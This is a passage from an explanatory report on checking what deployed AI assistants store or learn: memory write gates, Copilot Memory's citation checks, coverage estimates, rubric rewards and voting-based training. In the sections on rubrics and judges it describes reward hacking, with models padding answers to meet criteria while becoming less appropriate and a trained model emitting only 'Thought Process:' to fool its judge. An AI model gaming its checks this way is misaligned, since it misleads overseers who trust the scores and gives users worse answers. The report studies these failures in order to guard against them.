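| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history, links and details | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history, links and details | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
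| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history, links and details | 88.5% | 97.4% |

The gates admitted between 59 and just under 90 percent of the unsupported notes. Without a gate, 20 percent of the stored notes would be unsupported, and these gates would lower that to between 14 and 19 percent. None of the three judges is a leading model as of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

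A further experiment suggests why the judges did so badly. When an unsupported note combined several facts that appeared in the history, the Qwen model accepted it 65 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the method. When the researchers replaced those facts in the history with irrelevant passages of the same length, the model accepted the same note at most 10 percent of the time. The presence of the individual facts seems to make the judge miss that the history doesn't connect them.

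More thorough checking does not reliably fix the problem. For supported notes, the researchers had the judges confirm four additional statements, all true. Qwen's acceptance rate barely changed, but Gemma's fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 percent.

A gate can do harm by admitting a distorted note or by rejecting a correct one, so it can't make memory safe simply by rejecting more. In a controlled test, a model answered questions with a correct note, a distorted note or no note in its prompt. On questions that the distortion affected, the distorted note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. On questions that needed the note, leaving it out raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points. The increases are this large because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on the note.

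Notes can also become wrong after they pass the check. Many systems periodically merge and rewrite their notes to save space. In notes that Gemma wrote, the share with the wrong timing rose from 8.4 percent at first writing to 69.7 percent by the fourth round, and the share that confused plans or possibilities with events rose from 15.8 to 78.1 percent. The records and settings also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is a good reason to treat every rewrite as a new note and check it against the original conversation.

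Sharma and colleagues found a more specific remedy for plans, a gate that sorts each statement into speculation, completed event, correction or other, and holds speculation outside the user's profile. The gate stores each held item with one condition that would confirm the plan and one that would cancel it, and compares later messages with both. It would hold "I may move to Harbour Ward" until the resident said they had moved or had decided to stay.

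On 60 conversations, a system that copied stated values directly recorded 87.5 percent of the unfulfilled plans as facts while they were still open. The gate reduced this to zero and raised the accuracy of final answers from 65 to 95 percent. On the 147 harder conversations, 3.4 to 5.7 percent of such plans were still in the profile as facts at the end. The main remaining weakness is in the step before the gate, where the system has to match a statement to a field such as "home city". It neither stores nor holds a plan that matches no field.

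### Keeping the verdict with the note

Zhang and Li's gate and Liu and Zhao's gate each use a verdict only once, to admit or reject a note, so a note that barely passes is then treated the same as one with overwhelming support. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verdict as part of the note.

MemGuard stores lessons from completed tasks, such as how to use a website or fix a kind of bug. After each task, a judge reads the record of what the agent did and gives scores from 1 to 5 for four things: whether the agent finished the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The judge sees the test output and error messages that the agent saw, but not the benchmark's hidden answers.

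MemGuard averages the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates its confidence in the result. A lesson becomes active only if its average is at least 0.70 and the confidence is at least 0.60. MemGuard rejects the other lessons, keeps them as provisional or turns them into warnings. For example, an agent that edited the first row of a filtered table might learn "edit the first row", which fails whenever the table has a different order. MemGuard would instead store a warning to check the row's identity before editing.

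The system stores each lesson with its score, confidence, label and the time of the verdict. Later searches use this information as well as relevance to rank lessons, and they rank old or disputed ones lower. When two lessons conflict, the system uses the verdicts to help choose between them.

Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a version that used the same judge only to filter lessons when they were written to memory. MemGuard had the higher average success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. The stored verdicts may not account for the whole gain, because MemGuard also merges duplicates and archives old lessons, which the filter-only version does not. In a separate test, a simpler MemGuard that kept only the label and the confidence scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower, so the finer scores help a little.

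The researchers found 60 false acceptances in a sample of 800 of the judge's verdicts and tracked what happened to them. MemGuard's other rules kept 38 out of active memory. Of the 22 that became active, 18 were later retrieved, 12 influenced an action, and 6 were linked to a failed task. MemGuard used 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than an agent with no memory. It used fewer than the other memory systems in the comparison because its agents needed fewer steps, which offset part of the tokens used by the extra checks.

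### Checking again when the note is used

Checking a note in March may not help in August if the facts have changed. GitHub, which hosts software projects, faced this problem with Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Developers change code constantly. They also work on separate copies called branches, some of which they abandon, so a note that is right about one branch can be wrong about another.

GitHub's Copilot stores each note with citations to lines of code. In GitHub's example, Copilot finds that a version number appears in three files and stores a note that the three must match, with the location of each. GitHub instructs a later agent to read those lines in the current branch before applying the note. If the code contradicts the note, the agent should store a corrected version. If the cited lines still support the note and it is useful, the agent should store it again with a new date.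 GitHub also considered a background service to tidy the notes, but judged it complex and expensive, and it would still have needed a way to handle changes at the time of use.

According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot uses only facts that pass this check. It deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days, though successfully checking and using a fact may restart the 28 days. Copilot can keep facts from proposed changes that developers never adopted, because it uses those facts only if the current code supports them. It creates facts about a project only from the activity of people with permission to change that project.

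Copilot Memory is still in public preview. Individual subscribers have it by default but can opt out (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, March 2026). For organisations, an administrator has to turn it on (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, June 2026).

GitHub compared agents with and without memory in ordinary use. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. For code review, 77 percent of the feedback on review comments was positive with memory and 75 percent without. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. But they measure the benefit of the whole memory system, and GitHub did not include a group of agents that used notes without checking them.

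In the most direct test of the check itself, GitHub planted notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that the agents found the contradictions in every case, but does not say how many cases there were. A harder test would use notes that cite real lines but misinterpret them.

When a note describes what the code does, the code is both the source and the subject, so being supported by the code is nearly the same as being true. But three files with the same version number show only that the numbers match now, not that something will break if they differ. The check is even weaker for personal preferences, such as a preferred style of comment, because there is no code to consult. According to the documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" about whether a preference still applies.

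### Testing whether a new memory helps

Some notes are advice, such as "try small cases first", and checking them against a source makes little sense. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, test such notes by their results. Their system, Janus, works alongside an existing memory system that rewrites its notes after every task. Janus can run a small set of past tasks with the old memory and again with the new one, then keep whichever version scores higher.

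Doing this after every task would be slow, so Janus does it only after unusual changes. It represents each version of the memory as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the direction of the latest change and the average direction of recent ones. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, Janus runs the comparison. Otherwise it accepts the new version unchecked.

The comparison uses up to 25 tasks. Twelve represent the range of work so far, eight are ones where an earlier choice of memory changed whether the answer was right, and five are recent. In one case, the old memory scored 58.3 percent and the new one scored 25.0 percent, so Janus restored the old one.

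Across six benchmarks, Janus raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the memory system. The gains on individual benchmarks look less stable. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 73.4 percent without Janus and 81.5 percent with it, using 20 stored comparison tasks. With 15 tasks, accuracy was only 74.9 percent, and with 25 it was 76.9 percent. Janus ran a comparison after 72 percent of updates on that benchmark, so the saving in comparisons was modest. On short programming problems, it ran one after only 12 to 20 percent of updates.

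Janus depends on past tasks whose answers the system can score. Like the regression tests on weight updates, it will miss a false note that none of its tasks use.

### Which design fits which note

Checking a note only once, when it is written, makes most sense when the evidence will be gone later or is unlikely to change. If the city deletes conversations after 30 days, the assistant has to compare a note with the conversation before then. A single check also takes a fixed amount of work, however often the assistant uses the note. When a model learns by changing its weights, a check before the change is hard to replace, because a model that answers from its weights has no citation to reread.

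Even a perfect check when a note is written can't keep it from going out of date. If 2 percent of the addresses in a memory change each month, about 22 percent of those that were right when written will be out of date after a year. For facts like these, it is better to check a note when the agent uses it, as long as the source is still available and quick to read. Notes that are never used then need no checking. But this adds work to every use, and it fails if the agent skips the check.

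Keeping the verdict with the note is more useful for lessons from past work, because repeating the check would mean repeating the task, and the evidence ranges from one lucky success to repeated success. The verdict can also be revised as later evidence arrives, such as feedback after a task. A comparison like Janus's suits general advice when there is a steady supply of similar tasks that can be scored.

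An assistant can combine these designs. The city's assistant could check a note about a resident against the conversation once, when it writes the note, and hold any plans until the resident confirms them. It could store the housing office's address with a link to the directory entry, and reread that entry before giving anyone the address. An outdated note would then do little harm, because the assistant would use it mainly to find the directory entry.

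## How much of what a deployed model meets can be checked

The assistant can easily check the housing office's address by rereading the city's directory, but much of what residents say isn't in any directory. If a write gate admits only what an external check confirms, the model can't learn anything the check doesn't cover.

### What could settle a claim

Claims differ in what could show them to be right or wrong.

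| What could settle it | Something a resident might say |
|---|---|
| A program or a proof | "At 640 a month, my rent comes to 7,680 a year." |
| A public source | "The housing office is on Station Road." |
| Only the user | "I prefer letters to phone calls." |
| Only time | "The waiting list will be shorter by spring." |
| Nothing that people agree on | "Families should get flats before single people." |

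Economists and lawyers also distinguish between what can and can't be verified when they write contracts. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that you can insure yourself against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish whether it rained. You may know that you feel discouraged, but nobody else can confirm it. Like the court, an assistant usually has only a resident's word as evidence of the resident's preferences.

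Some claims that can't be checked when a model makes them can be checked later. A forecast of how long a city's waiting list will be in spring can be checked if the city publishes the figure. The effect of advice is harder to check. If an assistant tells people to call at eight to avoid the queue, it seldom receives a report of what happened, and one quick call doesn't show that calling at eight made the difference.

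Even within the first class, some problems may be checkable only during training. *Rethinking Verifiability*, an essay on problems with checkable answers, distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own test cases from a competition mathematics problem that is checkable because someone holds the answer. Developers can train a model on thousands of such mathematics problems with an answer key, but a deployed model has no key for a new problem, so the share of problems that can be checked can be much lower after release than in training.

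### What an operator can afford to check

Suppose a resident says that the waiting room is quiet on Tuesdays. The city could settle this by having someone count visitors for a month, but it probably wouldn't pay for that to confirm one note. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines the share of tasks whose results people can afford to verify as

*m*ᴴ = ∫₀¹ 𝟙[*c*ᴴ(*i*) < *B*] d*i*

The integral runs over all tasks. A task *i* counts as 1 if a human expert can verify its result within an acceptable time and at a cost, *c*ᴴ(*i*), below the budget *B*, and as 0 otherwise. Tasks that cost more than the budget to verify are "economically unverifiable", even though someone could verify them with enough money. The right budget depends on what the claim is worth, so the city might pay a clerk to confirm an address that thousands of people will ask for.

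Clerks would quickly run out of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck at a company that uses AI agents heavily. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, and longer to check it.

Automatic checks cost less, but wider coverage tends to bring more errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests ways of tracing the numbers in AI-written papers back to the evidence behind them. A strict program that costs nothing to rerun certified 23 percent of the claims. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, covered far more. On 129 claims that people had labelled, it accepted 91 of the 94 traceable ones, but also 11 of the 35 untraceable ones, a false acceptance rate of about 31 percent. Of the 52 claims that both the program and the model accepted, 51 were traceable,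 but these made up only 54 percent of all the traceable claims. An operator therefore has to decide how many errors to tolerate before asking how much a checker covers.

### What people bring to assistants

No published study seems to have measured what share of an assistant's traffic or stored memories an external check could settle. Outsiders would struggle to measure this because, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes, a few laboratories hold most of the data on real use, and public collections lean towards casual use. The available evidence, such as data on what people ask about, is indirect.

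*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by economists and OpenAI researchers, sorted messages by topic. Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025) gives rounded shares of 28 percent each for practical guidance and writing, 21 percent for seeking information, 8 percent for technical help and 6 percent for images and other media. Programming made up 4 percent and mathematics 3 percent, so the two kinds of work with the strongest checks accounted for about one message in fourteen.

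Claude's users do more technical work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* sorts conversations by their main output. Explanations account for 17 percent, documents and reports for 15 percent, guidance for 11 percent, and code and other technical work for about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts coding at 35 percent of use on Claude's website and apps in February. The two figures for technical work probably differ because one is based on output and the other on the kind of work.

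A request's topic is only a rough guide to what a gate could check. Many requests have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorted filtered requests from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, into 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended ones. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model labelled 377 of 500 WildChat requests as having more than one valid answer.

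A request can have several valid answers and still be checkable. Many different programs sort a list correctly, and the same tests work for all of them. A bigger obstacle is that more than 75 percent of the 500 requests were underspecified. If a resident asks for "a good letter to my landlord", the check depends on whether "good" means firm or friendly, which only the resident can say.

An open-ended request can produce an answer full of checkable claims. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this directly. It extracted the factual claims from ChatGPT's answers in 3,000 English conversations from WildChat, excluding mathematics and coding. Only a third of the users' messages asked for information outright. In one conversation, a user asked for a fake lawsuit over a punch in a park in Ontario, and ChatGPT based it on a "Torture Act" that does not exist.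 In another, a story about English knights in Japan included statements about 14th-century samurai customs.

The researchers used two extraction methods, one of them from VeriScore, and people then judged 100 claims from each.

| Extraction method | Claims per conversation | Conversations with any claim | Claims worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 10.4 | 45.1% | 40% |
| VeriScore's method | 30.3 | 79.0% | 64% |

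A claim counted as worth checking if someone would need an outside source to verify it, which excludes statements like "Water is wet". Between 18 and 76 percent of ChatGPT conversations contained at least one such claim, depending on the methods. These figures don't measure how much can be checked, because a claim can need a source that doesn't exist. They also describe what ChatGPT told its users, whereas a write gate also has to handle what users tell the assistant.

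### What assistants store about their users

Stored memories are closer to the candidates a gate would see, because the assistant has already chosen them as worth keeping. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of these entries without an explicit request from the user.

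The entries were mostly about the users. About 28 percent contained personal data as the law defines it, such as names or details of someone's economic situation. About 52 percent described the user's state of mind, and 73 percent of those recorded a desire, such as a wish to make meaningful changes in life. About 38 percent of all entries therefore recorded a desire, which no directory or test can verify.

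Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from what the user had written. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is only a reasonable guess. Some of the low ratings were probably too low, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

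Nearly every entry can thus be checked against the conversation. A public source could fully settle at most about half of them, and probably far fewer, since the other half includes entries like "X is preparing for a job interview".

The sample is small, with entries from 65 people. GPT-4o assigned most of the labels. Its labels matched the human reviewers' 93 percent of the time for states of mind but only 74 percent for personal data.

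### How often a search reaches a verdict

A search can settle a much larger share of claims about the world when their subject is well known. *LLMpedia* had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each new article. On a random sample of subjects, the evidence supported 68.4 percent of the claims, refuted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent undecided.

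| Links from the starting article | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of claims refuted hardly changes with distance, but the share left undecided grows about tenfold, largely because Wikipedia covers fewer of the more distant subjects. Better sources sometimes help. For an article on an annual conference of language researchers, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and a wider set of websites supported another five. But 28.2 percent of the subjects missing from Wikipedia had no usable web evidence.

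In LLMpedia, 70 percent of claims received a verdict. That falls between two of the earlier retrieval results, 58 percent for Song and colleagues' reviewers and 98 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

### An estimate for 1,000 candidates

These figures allow a rough, illustrative estimate. Suppose an assistant takes one candidate for learning from each of 1,000 ChatGPT messages, with topics in the same proportions as in the 2025 study. The table shows how many candidates would get a verdict under three sets of assumptions.

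| Topic | Candidates | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 210 | 122 (58%) | 147 (70%) | 206 (98%) |
| Practical guidance | 280 | 28 (10%) | 84 (30%) | 168 (60%) |
| Writing | 280 | 0 (0%) | 28 (10%) | 84 (30%) |
| Technical help | 80 | 24 (30%) | 48 (60%) | 72 (90%) |
| Images and everything else | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **174** | **307** | **530** |

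Only the percentages for seeking information come from experiments, and the others are guesses. Practical guidance includes lessons and health facts, which have sources, but also creative ideas and advice whose results appear only later. A checker can compare a translation or summary with the original text, but it can't determine whether a birthday message is warm enough. Technical questions are checkable when tests exist or a program can do the calculation, but many people paste in code without the rest of the project.

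Coverage in the middle case is about 31 percent, and the plausible range is wide. The guess about practical guidance affects coverage most. Raising it from 10 to 60 percent adds 140 verdicts, while raising the guess about technical help from 30 to 90 percent adds only 48.

The mix of topics matters less than one might expect. If technical work made up a sixth of the candidates, as in Anthropic's June figures, and the other topics shrank in proportion, middle coverage would rise to 33 percent. It would be 39 percent if technical work made up 35 percent. A coding agent that works only on projects with good tests would have much higher coverage.

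The estimate also assumes that every message is equally likely to produce a candidate, which seems unlikely given the memory data. If the assistant mostly keeps facts about its users, as ChatGPT did, the share of candidates that can be checked against an independent source will be lower than estimated.

### Counting claims instead of conversations

Counting one candidate per message is a simplification, since an answer can contain dozens of claims. Suppose instead that we count 1,000 claims from the WildChat conversations, and that a search gives a verdict on 70 percent of those worth checking. With the simple prompt, 400 claims are worth checking and 280 get a verdict, so coverage is 28 percent. With VeriScore's method, 640 are worth checking and 448 get a verdict, so coverage is 45 percent. If we count only the claims worth checking, coverage of the same conversations is 70 percent by either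 method.

If a gate can only accept or hold whole conversations, every claim in a conversation needs a verdict before the model can learn from it. At the rates above, the simple prompt finds about 4 claims worth checking in a conversation, and VeriScore's method finds about 19. If each claim independently has a 70 percent chance of getting a verdict, every claim gets one in 24 percent of conversations with 4 claims (0.7⁴) and in 0.1 percent of those with 19. The true shares would be higher, because a search that finds one fact about a subject often finds others. Still, the model can learn much more if the gate can accept single claims and hold the rest.

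The cost of checking also rises with the number of claims. DeepFact-Eval, the most accurate of the GPT-4.1 checkers in the earlier comparison, cost $1.16 per claim, or about $5 for a conversation with 4 claims and $22 for one with 19. Checking ten claims at a time would cut this to roughly $1 to $4, but with more false acceptances. Prices have probably fallen since, but few operators would pay even the lower amount for every conversation. A city might check only claims that would change an answer many people receive, and would then check far less than 28 percent of all claims.

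### Will AI master whatever is easy to verify?

The AI researcher Jason Wei noted in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025) that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

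The reasoning is that reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of which attempts were better. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026) summarises the post as saying that a task is easy to verify when it has an objective answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or thorough tests in advance.

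Results in mathematics and programming fit this law well. Lean meets nearly all of these conditions, and a general model with Lean's feedback now proves almost every Putnam problem in a standard collection. But the law concerns skills that a model can practise, and a write gate mostly has to judge single claims. Practising on other addresses does not show where the housing office is. It can make a model better at searching for the address, but that raises coverage only if somebody has published it.

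Factual claims are often harder to check than to make. Wei's own examples include an essay that takes less time to write than to fact-check, and a scientific hypothesis that takes a moment to propose and years to test. A resident can type four claims in ten seconds, and the assistant may need several minutes and a few dollars to check them, which gives an advantage to anyone who wants to overload the gate.

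Being able to check the result of a task is also not enough to train a model on it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations by how well reinforcement learning could teach them. In its index, a perfectly verifiable task that can't be simulated scores no better than an easily simulated task that can't be verified. The city could check whether a new reminder letter reduced unpaid rent, but each trial takes months and affects real tenants, so a model can't make a thousand attempts. The ratings are a language model's judgments, not results of training runs, so they are better evidence that checkable tasks can be hard to learn than of how well a model could learn any particular job.

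### How far coverage could grow

There are good reasons to expect coverage to rise. Developers keep building environments where software can be run and tested, translation into formal statements is improving, and rubrics and judges now provide scores for work that had none. The 1,000-candidate estimate roughly indicates how much each could add.

If every technical request came with adequate tests, the middle estimate would rise by 32 verdicts. Formal translation would add few more, because only 3 percent of messages are about mathematics and an ordinary program can check most everyday calculations.

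How-to advice offers more opportunity for checking, since it makes up about 9 percent of ChatGPT messages. *How2Everything* (2026) collects procedures from web pages and has a judge compare a model's instructions with the published ones to find critical failures, such as a missing step or a wrong temperature. The judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 80.5 percent of the time. Training on its verdicts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.3 to 43.5 percent, and larger judges also found an improvement.

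This method makes it possible to grade advice, but the grade is weaker than a test result. The judge passed about 20 percent of the procedures that people had found faulty. Even after training and a screening test, the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody carried out the instructions. The method also needs a published procedure for the same goal, which a deployed model may not have. If it could grade all 90 how-to candidates anyway, the middle estimate would rise by another 63.

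If searches also settled 98 percent of the information requests, another 59 candidates would get a verdict. All three improvements together would raise coverage from 31 to 46 percent. Of the 539 candidates still without a verdict, 252 involve writing, 150 are images and miscellaneous requests, and most of the rest are requests for guidance other than how-to advice.

The opposing argument is that much everyday knowledge will remain beyond the reach of such checks because it concerns what one person wants, what happened in private or what people disagree about. The memory data strongly support this, since about half of the entries concern the user's state of mind. The conversation data support it less well, because creative or personal exchanges can contain facts that a source could confirm or refute. Counting those exchanges as entirely uncheckable overstates how much can't be checked.

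Local facts lie somewhere between the two. A small office's opening hours may not be on any web page today, but the city could add them to its directory in an afternoon. A resident's preference for letters will never be in a public source. The assistant can ask again, but it will still have only the resident's word.

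## What happens to what cannot be checked

An external check can probably settle only about a third of what an assistant might learn from its users. For the rest, the operator can drop the claim, accept a weaker check, wait for an outcome, ask a person, or hold the claim until more evidence arrives.

### Dropping the remainder

The harm from dropping a candidate depends on whether it would have taught a skill or a fact. Many examples can teach the same skill, so a model's training barely suffered when Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of its correct programs. But a fact may be reported by only one person. If one resident mentions the ramp behind the housing office and the gate drops the message, the assistant will keep telling wheelchair users that it knows of no ramp. Judges that reject true claims for lack of a source cause this kind of loss, and a missing note can do as much harm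 as a distorted one.

Dropping the candidates without a verdict also changes the mix of what a model learns. Under the middle assumptions of the 1,000-candidate estimate, technical help makes up 8 percent of all candidates but 16 percent of those with a verdict, while writing falls from 28 percent to 9 percent. A gate that accepted only tests and proofs would shift the mix much further towards code and mathematics.

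The tilt would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. There is some reason to expect this from reinforcement learning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it generalises better than fine-tuning on examples, which relies more on memorising them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models forget more when training moves them further from where they started. The JURY-RL models trained only on mathematics, and their average score rose across nine benchmarks that included coding and general knowledge. But the average doesn't show which subjects improved, and it is little evidence of improvement at writing letters or giving advice.

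Other results suggest that the transfer is partial. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, cites an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for problems with one right answer and judged rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either kind alone. If skill at checkable problems had carried over completely, adding the open-ended questions should not have helped. Training can also damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi cite a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose score on a general science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training with a faulty checker. The checker's errors may explain that fall better than the narrow subject of the training does.

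No amount of transfer would tell the assistant about the ramp, of course.

### Judging with written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge reads the answer, decides which criteria it meets, and the training system turns those decisions into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In one version of their method,

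reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

Suppose a resident asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The two essential criteria might be that the letter describes the fault and that it asks for a repair by a certain date. It should also give the address (important), stay polite (optional) and avoid threatening to stop paying rent (pitfall). A letter that leaves out the date but meets every other criterion scores 2.9 out of 3.9, or 0.74.

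In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score. This usually worked better. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 health conversations, and tested the model on 1,000 others against criteria that physicians had written.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
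| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but so did the reference answer, which a deployed model does not have for a new question. Without a reference answer, the rubric did about as well as a plain score from a judge that had one. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. In a separate experiment on science, training with rubrics improved results on multiple-choice questions by up to 7 percent compared with training on a judge's overall score. Practice on open-ended answers can therefore help with checkable ones too.

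The landlord letter shows a weakness of adding up points. Without a date, the letter may not get the boiler repaired, yet it loses only a quarter of the reward, and extra politeness can recover some of that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical advice. As training went on, answers met more of the criteria but became less appropriate, by physicians' standards, than the untrained model's. In one answer to an emergency, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. The paper's remedy is to group the criteria into a few larger requirements, so that minor advice can't make up for missing the main decision.

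A better judge solves only part of this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge gave credit for criteria that stronger judges said the answers had not met. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited medical criteria that were credited by mistake grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong judge, this share did not grow. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they still preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent of questions, because the criteria, though correctly applied, left out things that mattered.

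### When the judge rewards nothing at all

Training against a judge can also collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judging its answers. Partway through, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the trained model was tested on 5,000 new questions, 94.26 percent of its outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90 percent of the model's outputs correct.

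This was a single run, but other judges have shown the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues gave ten empty or nearly empty answers, such as a colon or the word "Solution", to judges that also had the right answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 66.8 percent of them, GPT-4o 14.6 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

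One possible cause of false acceptances is that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own solution, rather than the answer it was supposed to grade, with the reference. Consistent with this explanation, leaving the question out of the prompt cut the Qwen judge's false acceptances on grade-school mathematics from 87.6 percent to zero. On general reasoning questions, they fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

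Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. These judges accepted almost none of the empty answers and still agreed well with people on ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody had tested these judges in reinforcement learning, where a model has thousands of attempts to find another weakness. They cite a similar repair that prevented collapse in training, although another search found new strings that fooled the repaired judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

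### Letting the model vote

A model can also learn from its own answers when the correct ones aren't provided. In test-time reinforcement learning, introduced by Zuo and colleagues, a model answers the same question 64 times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition, without their answers, raised its accuracy on them from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, although accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

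At the start of training, the vote was right on 37 percent of the competition problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 12 twice, 24 three times and five other numbers once each. The vote picks 24. The five scattered answers correctly get no reward, so half of the rewards are right even though the vote is wrong. The share of correct rewards is higher when a model's mistakes are more scattered.

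The 92 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because training on the example problem will push the model towards the wrong answer, 24, however many other rewards are correct. Both right attempts earn 0 and three wrong ones earn 1. The true acceptance rate is 0 and the false acceptance rate is 3 in 8, so the index *J* is negative.

He and colleagues prove a general form of this. If the most common answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is right. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence. For 22 problems, training just made the model's initial answer more likely. The answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

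Training on votes was less stable with larger sets of problems. On about 17,000 mathematics problems, voting at first worked as well as an answer key. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. In a separate test, training stayed stable for all 600 steps on sets of 128 problems or fewer, but not on sets of 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. In one test with 32 problems, nearly all the votes were wrong, but the model still improved on other competition problems.

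A rising average can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which voting led three models to lose the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learn to solve only 0.7 percent, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

A deployed assistant handles thousands of different questions, so its workload is closer to the large training set than to the small one. Voting also cannot introduce a new fact. If the assistant has learned "Mill Street" as the answer, the most common answer across 64 attempts will still be Mill Street.

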